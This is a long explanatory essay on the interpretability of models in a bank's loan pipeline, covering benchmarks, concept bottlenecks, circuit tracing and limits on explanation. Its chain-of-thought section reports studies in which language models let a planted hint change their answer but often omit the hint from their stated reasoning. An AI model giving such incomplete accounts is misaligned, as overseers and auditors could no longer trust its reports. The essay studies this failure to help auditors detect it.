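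Second, a flexible model does worse on new cases than on its training data, because it has fitted some of the noise along with the pattern. Third, an analyst notices this by testing on held-back cases and switches to simpler models. When Semenova and colleagues imitated such an analyst on four real data sets, the testing procedure chose shallower and shallower trees as they added noise. Fourth, in a simpler class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. The researchers observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The argument about balls suggests that when the Rashomon set is large, even simpler models would do.

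This explanation works well for small and medium-sized data sets. It is less persuasive for very large ones, because the second step depends on the number of cases. With a million loans instead of a thousand, the typical measurement error falls from 1.4 points to 0.04. A flexible model is also less likely to fit random variation. The lender can then measure an advantage of half a point, which would be undetectable in the smaller test, and may want to keep it.

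### Where the argument fails

The argument fails when outcomes contain no noise and follow a complicated rule, because then only a few models may fit well, and all of them may be complicated. Rudin includes computer vision and language here, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The payslip also belongs here, since it has one correct monthly income. But problems without noise aren't always hard. Rudin and colleagues point out that almost any method can sort the handwritten digits in a well-known test set, because the digits look so different from one another.

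It also fails when someone tries to imitate an existing model. The outputs of a fixed model are a complicated function with no noise in them, so Rudin and colleagues expect a simpler copy to lose accuracy. If the bank wants to replace the vendor's fraud score and has only the vendor's scores to learn from, a short list of rules will probably reproduce them badly. If the bank has its own record of which applications were fraudulent, it can train the rules on that, and they may be as accurate as the vendor's model without resembling it.

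The assumptions can fail too. All the simple models may be far from any good model in the larger class, or the loss may change so sharply that a simple model close to a good one is still much worse. Semenova and colleagues say most of their conditions are hard to verify across the methods and data people use, so they recommend an indirect test. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a data set, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model.

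In these theorems, "simple" means "from a smaller or less flexible class", and a model can be simple in that sense without being readable. For example, one of the approximation results the paper cites concerns functions that take only a few constant values. Ten values are enough to match any function with outputs between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. But the regions where each value applies can have any shape, and a rule with ten outputs and thousands of exceptions would be no use to an auditor. The theory gives a reason to look for a readable model, but only a trial on the data can show whether one exists.

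For the same reason, FICO's data are a less severe test than they may seem. Rudin and colleagues infer from the difficulty of predicting these applicants that interpretable models should succeed on a much broader range of problems. But by their own theory, a simple model should do well on a noisy problem like this one, where nobody gets much beyond 73%. The theory faces a harder test on problems where good prediction is possible and depends on many inputs at once.

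### What the benchmarks found

Rudin co-authored all this theoretical work, so comparisons by other groups are especially useful. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Kruschel and colleagues, who used 20 data sets, half for predicting a yes-or-no answer and half for predicting a number. They compared seven kinds of additive model with two older interpretable methods (linear or logistic regression and decision trees) and five black boxes (random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks). The additive models were competitive with the black boxes in accuracy and did better on an interpretability score that combined six properties, such as smoothness and the number of inputs used.

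In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found that interpretable models were slightly but consistently less accurate than black boxes. They trained four kinds of black box on eight yes-or-no problems, including diabetes, spam and wine quality, and split each data set at random 20 times. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes, which supports Rudin's complaint about Breiman's idea of simplicity. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions between inputs, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent.

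The remaining 1.7 points may understate the loss of accuracy, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a developer would choose the best one for each problem. But the additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, which might have recovered some of the loss. None of the eight problems concerned credit. The researchers left out a German credit data set because most of its columns had only two values, so most of the additive model's curves would have been straight lines.

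A common compromise is for a bank to keep its black box and give the auditor a curve for each input. In the same study, Selbæk and Hammer built predictors by adding up such curves. The best, made from Shapley values, scored 0.895, slightly below the additive model they fitted directly. The bank would keep the accuracy of its black box, but the auditor's curves would leave out about as much as a plain additive model does.

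Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an additive model with pair terms on a much larger scale. They ran it on the 300 data sets of a public benchmark called TALENT, without adjusting its settings for each one, and ranked it among the methods for which TALENT already had results. It came 11th of 29 at predicting numbers, and 7th of 32 at both two-class and multi-class classification. They describe all three results as in the top third, though 11th of 29 falls just short. The model beat most of its rivals, but several black boxes ranked higher.

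Such a model is harder to read when it has more inputs. This one may include a term for every pair of inputs, so with the 23 inputs in FICO's data, an auditor could have to inspect 253 surfaces as well as 23 curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their model did less well without the pair terms on some of the data sets they tried. Published comparisons often class both versions as interpretable models, so an auditor offered an "additive model" should ask how many pair terms it has.

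The researchers also tested the models on new cases that differ from past ones, as the bank's might if it began lending to students. They removed a whole region of each data set from the training data, then tested the models on that region. They compared their additive model with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, on 22 data sets, using R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. R² fell for both methods, but it fell less for the additive model on 18 of the 22. The average difference was 0.25, but two data sets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for much of it. Without them the average is about 0.10. The researchers deliberately looked for regions that were hard to predict, and every problem involved predicting a number, so the result is encouraging for lenders but isn't direct evidence about them.

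Interpretable methods also differ from one another in accuracy. On their 137 problems of predicting a number, Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small trees, did best, and plain linear models were among the worst. On their 79 yes-or-no problems, the boosting machines had a slight lead, but most of the other methods had no stable order. The characteristics of a data set, such as its size or the balance between its classes, didn't predict which method would win. Since the study included no black-box models, it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. It does suggest that a bank should try several interpretable models before concluding that none is good enough. This search takes computing time. A program that looks for the best small tree took about a hundred times as long as one that grows a tree in the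 ordinary way, although the slower program's trees were smaller and nearly as accurate.

A newer kind of black box could change these comparisons. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks that developers train on many tables in advance and then apply to a new one. Neither Kruschel and colleagues nor Selbæk and Hammer included one. In 2025 Rudin wrote that the huge neural networks behind advances in vision and language had made no progress on noisy problems "because they can't". The theory doesn't establish that they can't, because it compares models fitted to the same data, whereas a foundation model also uses what it learned from other tables. That could help most when the new table is small. Chance still limits how well any model can predict who will default, but nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

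### What the cost looks like in credit

There is also evidence of a trade-off in credit scoring. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 algorithms on eight sets of consumer credit data. Combinations of many models, including random forests, ranked borrowers better than traditional techniques such as logistic regression. Because the comparison was with these traditional techniques, it provides little evidence about the additive models and optimised trees that researchers have developed since.

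Koklev himself measured how much accuracy models give up for monotonicity, a property that lenders and their supervisors want. A monotonicity constraint keeps an input's effect in one direction, as in the two-layer model. He trained boosted trees with and without such constraints, using three software libraries and five public data sets, with everything else the same. The table shows his results averaged over the three libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a default and 0 for a repayment). Lower scores are better.

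| Data set | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

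These are relative losses. If the unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.800, a loss of 1.1% would bring it down to 0.791. Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce accuracy on large data sets, and the Lending Club result is especially relevant because he trained on loans made up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. But the two largest data sets also have the fewest inputs, so it is hard to tell whether the losses there are small because of the number of cases or because there are few constraints. The German result is also uncertain, because the test had only 300 borrowers and the constrained model did slightly better with one of the libraries.

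In the Polish result, the constrained models ranked companies only a little worse, but their probabilities were much less accurate. A bank with a fixed cut-off could therefore lose more than it would expect from the AUC, so an auditor should check the accuracy of the probabilities as well.

Constraints alone don't make a model interpretable in the sense used here. An auditor could be sure that a higher income never counts against an applicant, but she couldn't follow the calculation through hundreds of trees. Koklev's figures measure only the loss of accuracy from providing that one assurance, and a model that a person can read from beginning to end may lose more.

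A loss of accuracy is easier to judge when it is converted into loans. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank, 1,000 of them would default, and the bank refuses the riskiest 2,000. Assume the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width. A black box with an AUC of 0.80 would refuse about 575 of the future defaulters, and a readable model with an AUC of 0.77 would refuse about 526. With the readable model, the bank would approve 49 more people who default and refuse 49 more who would have repaid. If a default costs $9,200 and a repaid loan earns $800, as in the earlier example, the readable model would leave the bank $490,000 worse off on $80 million of lending.

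Under the same assumptions, a gap of 1.7 points, as in Selbæk and Hammer's study, would mean about 28 more defaulters, and a gap of 0.2 points would mean about three more. The bank could easily accept three more defaulters in return for a model that its auditors can read. Accepting 49 more would be harder, and 49 people who would have repaid would also go without a loan.

### How losses add up along a pipeline

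All these figures are for single models. In a pipeline, small losses at several stages can add up to a large one. Suppose an applicant must pass three screens, for identity, fraud and credit. Each screen passes 95% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Together the screens pass 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, of good applicants. If interpretable versions pass only 93% each while catching the same number of bad applications, the pipeline passes 80.4%. The loss of two percentage points at each stage lowers the overall pass rate by more than five points, so about 530 more of every 10,000 good applicants are rejected.

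The calculation depends heavily on the screens making their errors independently. If all three reject the same good applicants, perhaps because each flags people who have recently moved, the pipeline passes 95% of good applicants with the black boxes and 93% with the readable models, a loss of two points. Real screens probably fall between these two cases. The bank can also replace just one screen at first, in which case the pipeline passes 83.9% if errors are independent.

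When a stage passes on a score instead of rejecting people, the effect of a less accurate score depends on how the next model uses it. In the loan pipeline, the default model can be retrained to give a weaker fraud or credit score less weight and rely more on income and debts, so the final decision might suffer little. If the default model still uses the weights it learned from the old score, the harm might be greater than expected. Testing each component separately can't show which will happen, so the bank would have to run the whole pipeline on past applications, once with the existing component and once with its readable replacement, and compare the decisions.

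### When reading a model makes it more accurate

Most benchmarks hold the data fixed, but in practice analysts can correct it. Rudin's main example comes from New York City, where from 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in the electricity network. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of cables from the nineteenth century. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models, correcting the data and training again. Power engineers could understand a logistic regression, and their comments exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about its origin. The team's most accurate models were short ones built on inputs refined in this way.

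Something similar could happen in the loan pipeline. Suppose the bank fits an additive model and plots the curve for monthly income. Predicted risk falls steadily up to $15,000 and then jumps. A loan officer notices the jump, checks some of the files, and finds that the payslip reader has been recording annual salaries as monthly ones, so a borrower who earns $30,000 a year appears to earn that much each month. Correcting those records might improve the default model more than any change of algorithm would.

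Rudin gives no figure for the improvement in New York, and she is also the person making the argument, so her account shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is. Such faults can also be found without a readable model. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the images, and she concedes that a black box with a separate explanation would also have revealed the problem. The bank could have plotted its black box's predictions against income and seen the same jump.

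Once the bank has corrected the records, it can also retrain the black box on them. The case for building a readable model, at least to check the data, is therefore stronger than the case for always using it to make the decisions. Rudin and colleagues recommend training black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with an interpretable model. A bank that keeps the results of both can show an auditor how much accuracy it would lose on its own applicants by using the readable model.

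## Can components that process text, images or speech be made interpretable?

The payslip reader is harder to interpret than any model of tabular data because its inputs don't have fixed meanings. In a scorecard, the income column holds income for every applicant, so its weight has one meaning. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels gives the payslip reader 1.4 million inputs, and a pixel in a given position may be part of a digit on one payslip and blank paper on the next. Words are only a little easier to interpret, since "net" can refer to pay after tax or be part of an employer's name. In a recorded phone call, the sound two seconds in depends on when the caller started speaking.

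A short model can't replace the reader either. A rule that copies the number to the right of the words "Gross pay" would work for one employer's layout, but payslips come in many layouts, and applicants photograph them at an angle or in poor light. Noise can help simple models compete on credit data, but it doesn't help them here. An auditor therefore has to deal with a large neural network. Researchers have tried building the network around named concepts, analysing the inside of a finished network, and reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.

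### Building the network around named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network scores an image on concepts that people chose in advance, and a simple model, often a weighted sum, makes the decision from those scores alone. If the bank used one to screen payslips for forgery, the concepts might include "the totals add up", "the typeface is consistent" and "the employer's address is present". An auditor could read the simple model like a scorecard. If the network got a concept wrong, a loan officer could correct it and see whether the decision changed.

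This works only if the scores contain no information beyond the concepts. Suppose the network scores the address concept at 0.94 for large employers and 0.91 for small ones. Both scores mean "present", but the second model could learn to use the difference to treat small employers' payslips as suspicious. Researchers call this leakage. A "hard" model guards against it by rounding each score to yes or no, while a "soft" model passes on the score itself or a longer list of numbers.

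*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft designs with an ordinary network on three sets of photographs. The table shows the share of images each classified correctly.

| Photographs | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Animals and objects (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
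| Everyday objects (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On the bird images, using concepts barely reduced accuracy. But PartImageNet has 158 classes and only 40 concepts, so many classes share the same parts. Even a model that received the correct yes-or-no answer for every concept classified only about 12% of the images correctly. The soft models reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must have come from something other than which parts were present. All six models identified the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so an auditor who checked only that would have noticed nothing wrong.

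Alshami and colleagues measure the leakage of a concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the right class in bits, I(c; y) is how much of it the true concept label removes, and I(ĉ; y) is how much the network's score removes. With two equally likely classes, the uncertainty is one bit. If the true label removes 0.2 bits and the score removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.3.

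A low leakage figure can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for three others, because it predicted the class from the image without using its concepts. Other designs deliberately include a bypass, described in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), that gives the second model information about the image in addition to the concepts.

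*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should have done no better than guessing. Their own design showed no sign of leakage, while another, which passes on continuous scores, leaked strongly. The test should also expose a model that ignores its concepts, because it would still classify images correctly.

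Concepts are a poor fit for the payslip reader itself, because no practical list of yes-or-no concepts would produce a number such as $3,200. They suit narrower jobs such as the forgery screen, if experts can list enough concepts and the bank can pay people to label them. If the list is too short, the bank may have to choose, as on PartImageNet, between a model that leaks and one that is right about 10% of the time.

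### Analysing a trained network from inside

Other researchers take an existing network and try to work out what it computes. As the network processes a payslip, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely represents just one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which might be amounts of money that follow the word "gross".

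An attribution graph traces how features lead to one particular output. The method, from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), replaces certain blocks of the network with transcoders, which imitate what a block does while using only a few features at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the steps. The analyst first adds an error term to each transcoder, equal to the difference between its output and the real block's, so that the combined model behaves exactly like the original on the input being studied, though not on others. The analyst then calculates the direct effect of each input word, feature and error term on each later feature and on the final output. This effect is what the earlier item contributed multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the later item responds to the earlier one. Finally, the analyst discards the weak links, which leaves a graph small enough to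 read.

The error terms show how much the features leave unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026) tested the method on GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters, both small by current standards. Roughly 80% of the influence from the input words to the output passed through features alone, and the rest passed through at least one error term. A person still has to interpret the graph, and *Circuit Tracing* reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The method does not reduce accuracy, because the original network still makes the decisions, but training the transcoders for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight specialised processors.

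*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends these graphs to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that takes both images and text, the closest published case to a payslip reader. Fine detail could be a problem. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 blocks of an image generator with transcoders, the pictures kept their composition and outlines, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Reading a payslip is a different task from generating an image, but it also depends on fine detail, because only a few small strokes distinguish $3,200 from $8,200.

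A more basic difficulty is that the features may not be the ones the network uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Suppose all the activations lie along one direction, v. An autoencoder can build v from two features,

d₁ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₂ = v cos θ − u sin θ,

where u is any direction at right angles to v. Adding them cancels u and leaves 2v cos θ. Another autoencoder can do the same with a different u, and if θ is close to 90 degrees, the two pairs of features have almost nothing in common. Two analysts could then give different accounts of the same network, both with perfect reconstructions.

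This is an artificial case, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a related problem in an experiment with activations generated from known features. Three kinds of autoencoder captured 67% to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common.

It may be easier to train a network that is simple inside. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a language model's weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest versions. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about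 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks of similar quality. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One network judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Auditors could use such predictions to decide where to look for errors before customers find them.

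But these tasks are far simpler than reading a payslip, and the researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect they will probably never match the most capable models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

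In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its intermediate steps. The account of the bracket circuit was useful because it matched the steps. An account that fitted only past outputs would have given no reason to expect trouble with longer lists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say this kind of research depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. Gao and colleagues accept that the conjecture may fail for more capable models, which might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

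### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The payslip reader might write that the gross pay line shows $1,600 and covers half a month, so the monthly income is $3,200. The bank could store this text with every application, and an auditor could read it without special training. But the text may leave out something that changed the answer.

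Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. An auditor could run a similar test by attaching a note to a payslip that the applicant reports an income of $3,700. If the reader changes its answer from $3,200 to $3,700, its reasoning ought to mention the note.

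*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of two models that are now old. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint, and the models' overall acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people had one of the lowest rates, 53.9%, which suggests that a model influenced by the note about the applicant's income may often fail to say so. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a bank that receives only the final answer from its vendor would miss most of the acknowledgements.

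The rate depends heavily on who or what judges the responses, so these figures don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Young found in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

Checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint is also an imperfect test of its faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that did not influence it. In the loan example, the note might lead the reader to look again and find a bonus it had missed. The reader's account of the bonus would then be true but incomplete. An auditor would still want to know about the note, since another applicant's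 note might be false.

Researchers have begun to compare a model's written reasoning with the computation behind it. The method in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), by Wang, He and colleagues, translates the model's internal activity into words as it writes each part of its reasoning. A classifier then uses this record to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. This could help an auditor choose which files to examine, but the classifier is itself a statistical component, and someone has to measure its error rate.

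### A limit on complete explanations

Even with better tools, there is a mathematical limit on explanations that leave nothing out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, published the theorem in May 2026. For an input x and the right output y, it can be written as

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −log₂ Q(y \| x) | The log-perplexity, where Q(y \| x) is the probability the model gives to the right output. Lower is better. | 3 bits if the probability is 1/8, and 0 if it is 1 |
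| e | A completely faithful explanation: a text from which a fixed program can calculate the model's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes | "The output is 3200 with probability 1" |
| L\|e\| | The length of the explanation in characters, times the maximum number of bits per character | 700 bits for 100 characters of plain English, at 7 bits each |
| C(y \| x) | The complexity of the right output given the input: the length of the shortest program that produces y from x | Very small if y is a copy of x; about 3,300 bits if y is 1,000 random digits |
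| c | A constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output | |

The second logarithm is small, about 27 bits for an explanation of 10,000 bits. Averaging both sides over all inputs and correct outputs gives the general form of the theorem. Up to small terms, the average log-perplexity plus the average length of the explanation is at least the average complexity.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. A program can use e to calculate the model's probability for every output, and a standard code can then identify y in at most −log₂ Q(y | x) + 4 bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x). The second logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. If the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation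 has to be long. Suzuki and Wang infer that when a task is complex and a model performs it well, an explanation of the model cannot be both readable and completely faithful.

The theorem places almost no constraint on a stage that outputs one bit, such as "forged" or "genuine". Either "print 0" or "print 1" will produce the right answer, however complicated the payslip, so C(y | x) is at most a small constant. The bound therefore allows even a very short explanation. The same is true of the payslip reader, because its output, a whole number below 10,000, takes only about 13 bits.

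The bound for single answers doesn't imply that the whole stage has a short explanation. Suppose a stage looks up each of a million application numbers in a random table of yeses and noes. Each answer is one bit, but nobody could describe the whole table in much less than a million bits.

Treating many decisions as one long output doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 10% of 10,000 borrowers default and nothing in their files predicts which ones. The complexity of the outcomes and the log-perplexity of a model that gives everyone a 10% risk are both about 4,690 bits, so the lower bound on the explanation's length is close to zero. As Suzuki and Wang point out, replacing the complexity with the uncertainty due to chance makes the bound uninformative about the explanation's length.

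The bound matters more when a stage writes long text. Suppose the right refusal letter has a complexity of 3,000 bits given the applicant's file, and the model gives that letter a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the small terms, the explanation has to contain the other 2,000 bits, which takes at least 285 characters at seven bits each, or about a short paragraph. For a single input, the bound can't be much more than the length of the output, because a program can always contain the output word for word.

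Such an explanation might also be useless to an auditor. If the model always adds the same legal notice to its letters, a completely faithful explanation could be just the notice and a statement that the model always prints it. This would meet the theorem's definition without giving any reason for the output. Suzuki and Wang note that their result can cover a network's internal steps if a record of them counts as part of the output. Even a one-bit stage then has a long output, and the bound may be much more demanding.

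A single explanation for all inputs is harder to provide. The weights and code are a completely faithful explanation, but they are too long to read in practice. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with seven billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night reads about four billion bits a year, so reading the model would take 14 years. The theorem doesn't rule out a shorter explanation of a particular payslip reader, but nobody has found one.

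Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that AI governance should assume every explanation is incomplete. This seems right for auditors, though the examples above suggest that it follows more from the size of the models than from the theorem. An auditor of the payslip reader needs to know whether it confuses weekly with monthly pay, or whether the employer's name affects the number it returns, but not how it would describe a holiday photograph. She could test the effect of the employer's name by putting 50 different names on copies of the same payslip.

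If a vendor chooses what an incomplete explanation leaves out, it could explain only the cases its model handles well, so the auditor should set the questions. She should also be wary of averages. If an explanation correctly predicts the reader's output on 98% of payslips, the other 2% could all come from one large employer, and the explanation would fail only for that employer's staff. The theorem doesn't help here, because it covers only complete explanations and doesn't measure how much an incomplete one leaves out.

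### Checking the output instead of the mechanism

The bank can avoid much of this difficulty with the payslip reader by checking its answer. It could require the reader to return the income, the payslip line that states it, for example "Gross pay, March: $3,200.00", and that line's position on the page. The loan officer can then compare the number with the line in a few seconds. Similarly, a system that transcribes phone calls could give the time of each statement so that an auditor can play it back.

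This gives the auditor evidence about each file. The check catches invented numbers, which appear on no line, and misread digits, which don't match the line. It still works if the vendor replaces its model, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal any weights. If each comparison takes 15 seconds, checking 10,000 payslips takes about 42 hours. Software could do it faster, but software that reads the line from the image is another statistical component and may make the same mistakes as the first.

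Some errors will pass because the reader may copy a real number from the wrong line, such as the total for the year so far, or treat two weeks' pay as a month's. Suppose it gets 100 of the 10,000 incomes wrong, and 60 of those numbers don't match the line it points to. A check that only compares numbers catches those 60 and misses the other 40. A person who also reads the label and the pay period should catch most of the 40, but not a second payslip that the reader skipped or a forged one that it read correctly. Checking files one at a time also doesn't show whether errors are more common for some groups, such as people whose payslips are in Spanish, so the bank has to compare error rates between groups.

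The reader may also point to a line that did not produce the number. Alshami and colleagues used three attribution methods to estimate how much of the evidence for each concept came from the part of the picture that the concept describes. On the everyday objects, the share was at most 10% for every model and method, even though most of the models identified the concepts with at least 96% accuracy. The shares may be low partly because the parts are small and the attributions are blurred. Still, a network can apparently give the right answer without relying mainly on the right part of the image. This makes no difference to the applicant's file if the number matches the correct line, but it could matter when an employer changes its layout and whatever the network was relying on disappears.

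The bank can't use the same check on the fraud score, because no line in an application states the probability that it is fraudulent.

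## Do explanations of the separate stages add up to an explanation of the decision?

Suppose a credit bureau's score is three times an applicant's monthly income in thousands of dollars, and the bank's model subtracts four times the same income from that score. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month has a score of 9 and a final result of 9 − 12, or −3. If her income rises to $4,000, her score rises to 12, but her final result falls to 12 − 16, or −4. The bureau can truthfully tell her that a higher income raises her score, and the bank can truthfully tell her that a higher score helps her application, but she would be wrong to conclude that a raise would help.

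An auditor with both formulas can substitute one into the other and find that the final result is minus the income. Verbal descriptions of the stages don't allow this. If the bank subtracted only twice the income, the pipeline would favour higher earners, yet the descriptions would stay the same: income raises the score, the score helps the applicant, and income also counts against her directly. The negative weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because among borrowers with the same credit score, those with higher incomes might have defaulted more often.

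*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) sets out a condition under which explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole. A reader must be able to use each part's explanation to reconstruct what that part computes, to within a chosen tolerance, and must also know how the parts connect. "The score is three times income" makes this reconstruction possible, but "the score rises with income" is too imprecise. Merry and colleagues want composition annotations to explain how the parts connect. Gauderis and colleagues have neural networks in mind, but the condition makes sense for any system with parts.

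The behaviour of the whole system follows from the reconstructions of its stages if they are exact. If they are only approximate, a small error in one stage can become a large error in the final result, because the tolerance applies to each stage separately. For example, if the bank's model multiplies the credit score by ten, a description within one point of the true score could put the final result ten points out.

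### When simple models vote

Questions about a whole system can be hard to answer even with an exact description of every part. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, in which several models vote on a decision. They count a model as interpretable if a computer can explain its decisions quickly, whether or not a person can follow the model, so a linear model with 3,000 inputs may do well by their standard but badly by Lipton's.

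They pose five questions about a decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a stable job, no missed payments and low debts. An applicant has a stable job and no missed payments but high debts, so the bank approves her. The table gives the answer to each question in her case, and how hard the question is to answer in general when inputs and outputs are yes-or-no.

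| Question | Answer for this applicant | One decision tree | One linear model | Linear models in a vote before it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these particular inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Her job and payment record do | Easy | Easy | 2 |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Two inputs | Hard | Easy | 5 |
| What is the smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse it? | One input, her job or her payment record | Easy | Easy | 2 |
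| If some inputs stay fixed, what share of the possible values of the others gives the same decision? | 75%, if only her job stays fixed | Easy | Hard | 1 |
| What is each input's Shapley value? | 1/3 each for job and payment record, −1/6 for debts | Easy | Hard | 1 |

(The Shapley values compare her with a random applicant who meets each condition half the time.)

A question is easy if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, a method whose number of steps is the square of the number of inputs takes 10,000 steps, while trying every combination takes about 10^30. The hard questions are NP-hard or similarly difficult, or harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a large vote, finding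 the smallest set that settles the decision is harder still, because even checking a proposed set is hard.

Bassan and colleagues prove the results for two linear models using the subset-sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact target. Suppose each yes-or-no input is worth some number of points. One model outputs yes if an applicant's total is at least 1,000, the other outputs yes if it is at most 1,000, and the system approves the applicant only if both output yes. Each model is trivial to explain alone. Together they approve only people with exactly 1,000 points, so finding out whether any change would get a refused applicant approved means solving a subset-sum problem.

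Votes between a few decision trees are much easier to analyse. Each tree sorts every applicant into one of its leaves, so three trees with 20 leaves each produce at most 8,000 combinations, and a computer can check them all. With 100 such trees there are up to about 10^130. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five questions remain easy, and the fifth is already hard for a single tree. Making the models smaller does not help if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones, which makes the analysis easier for a computer but not necessarily for a person.

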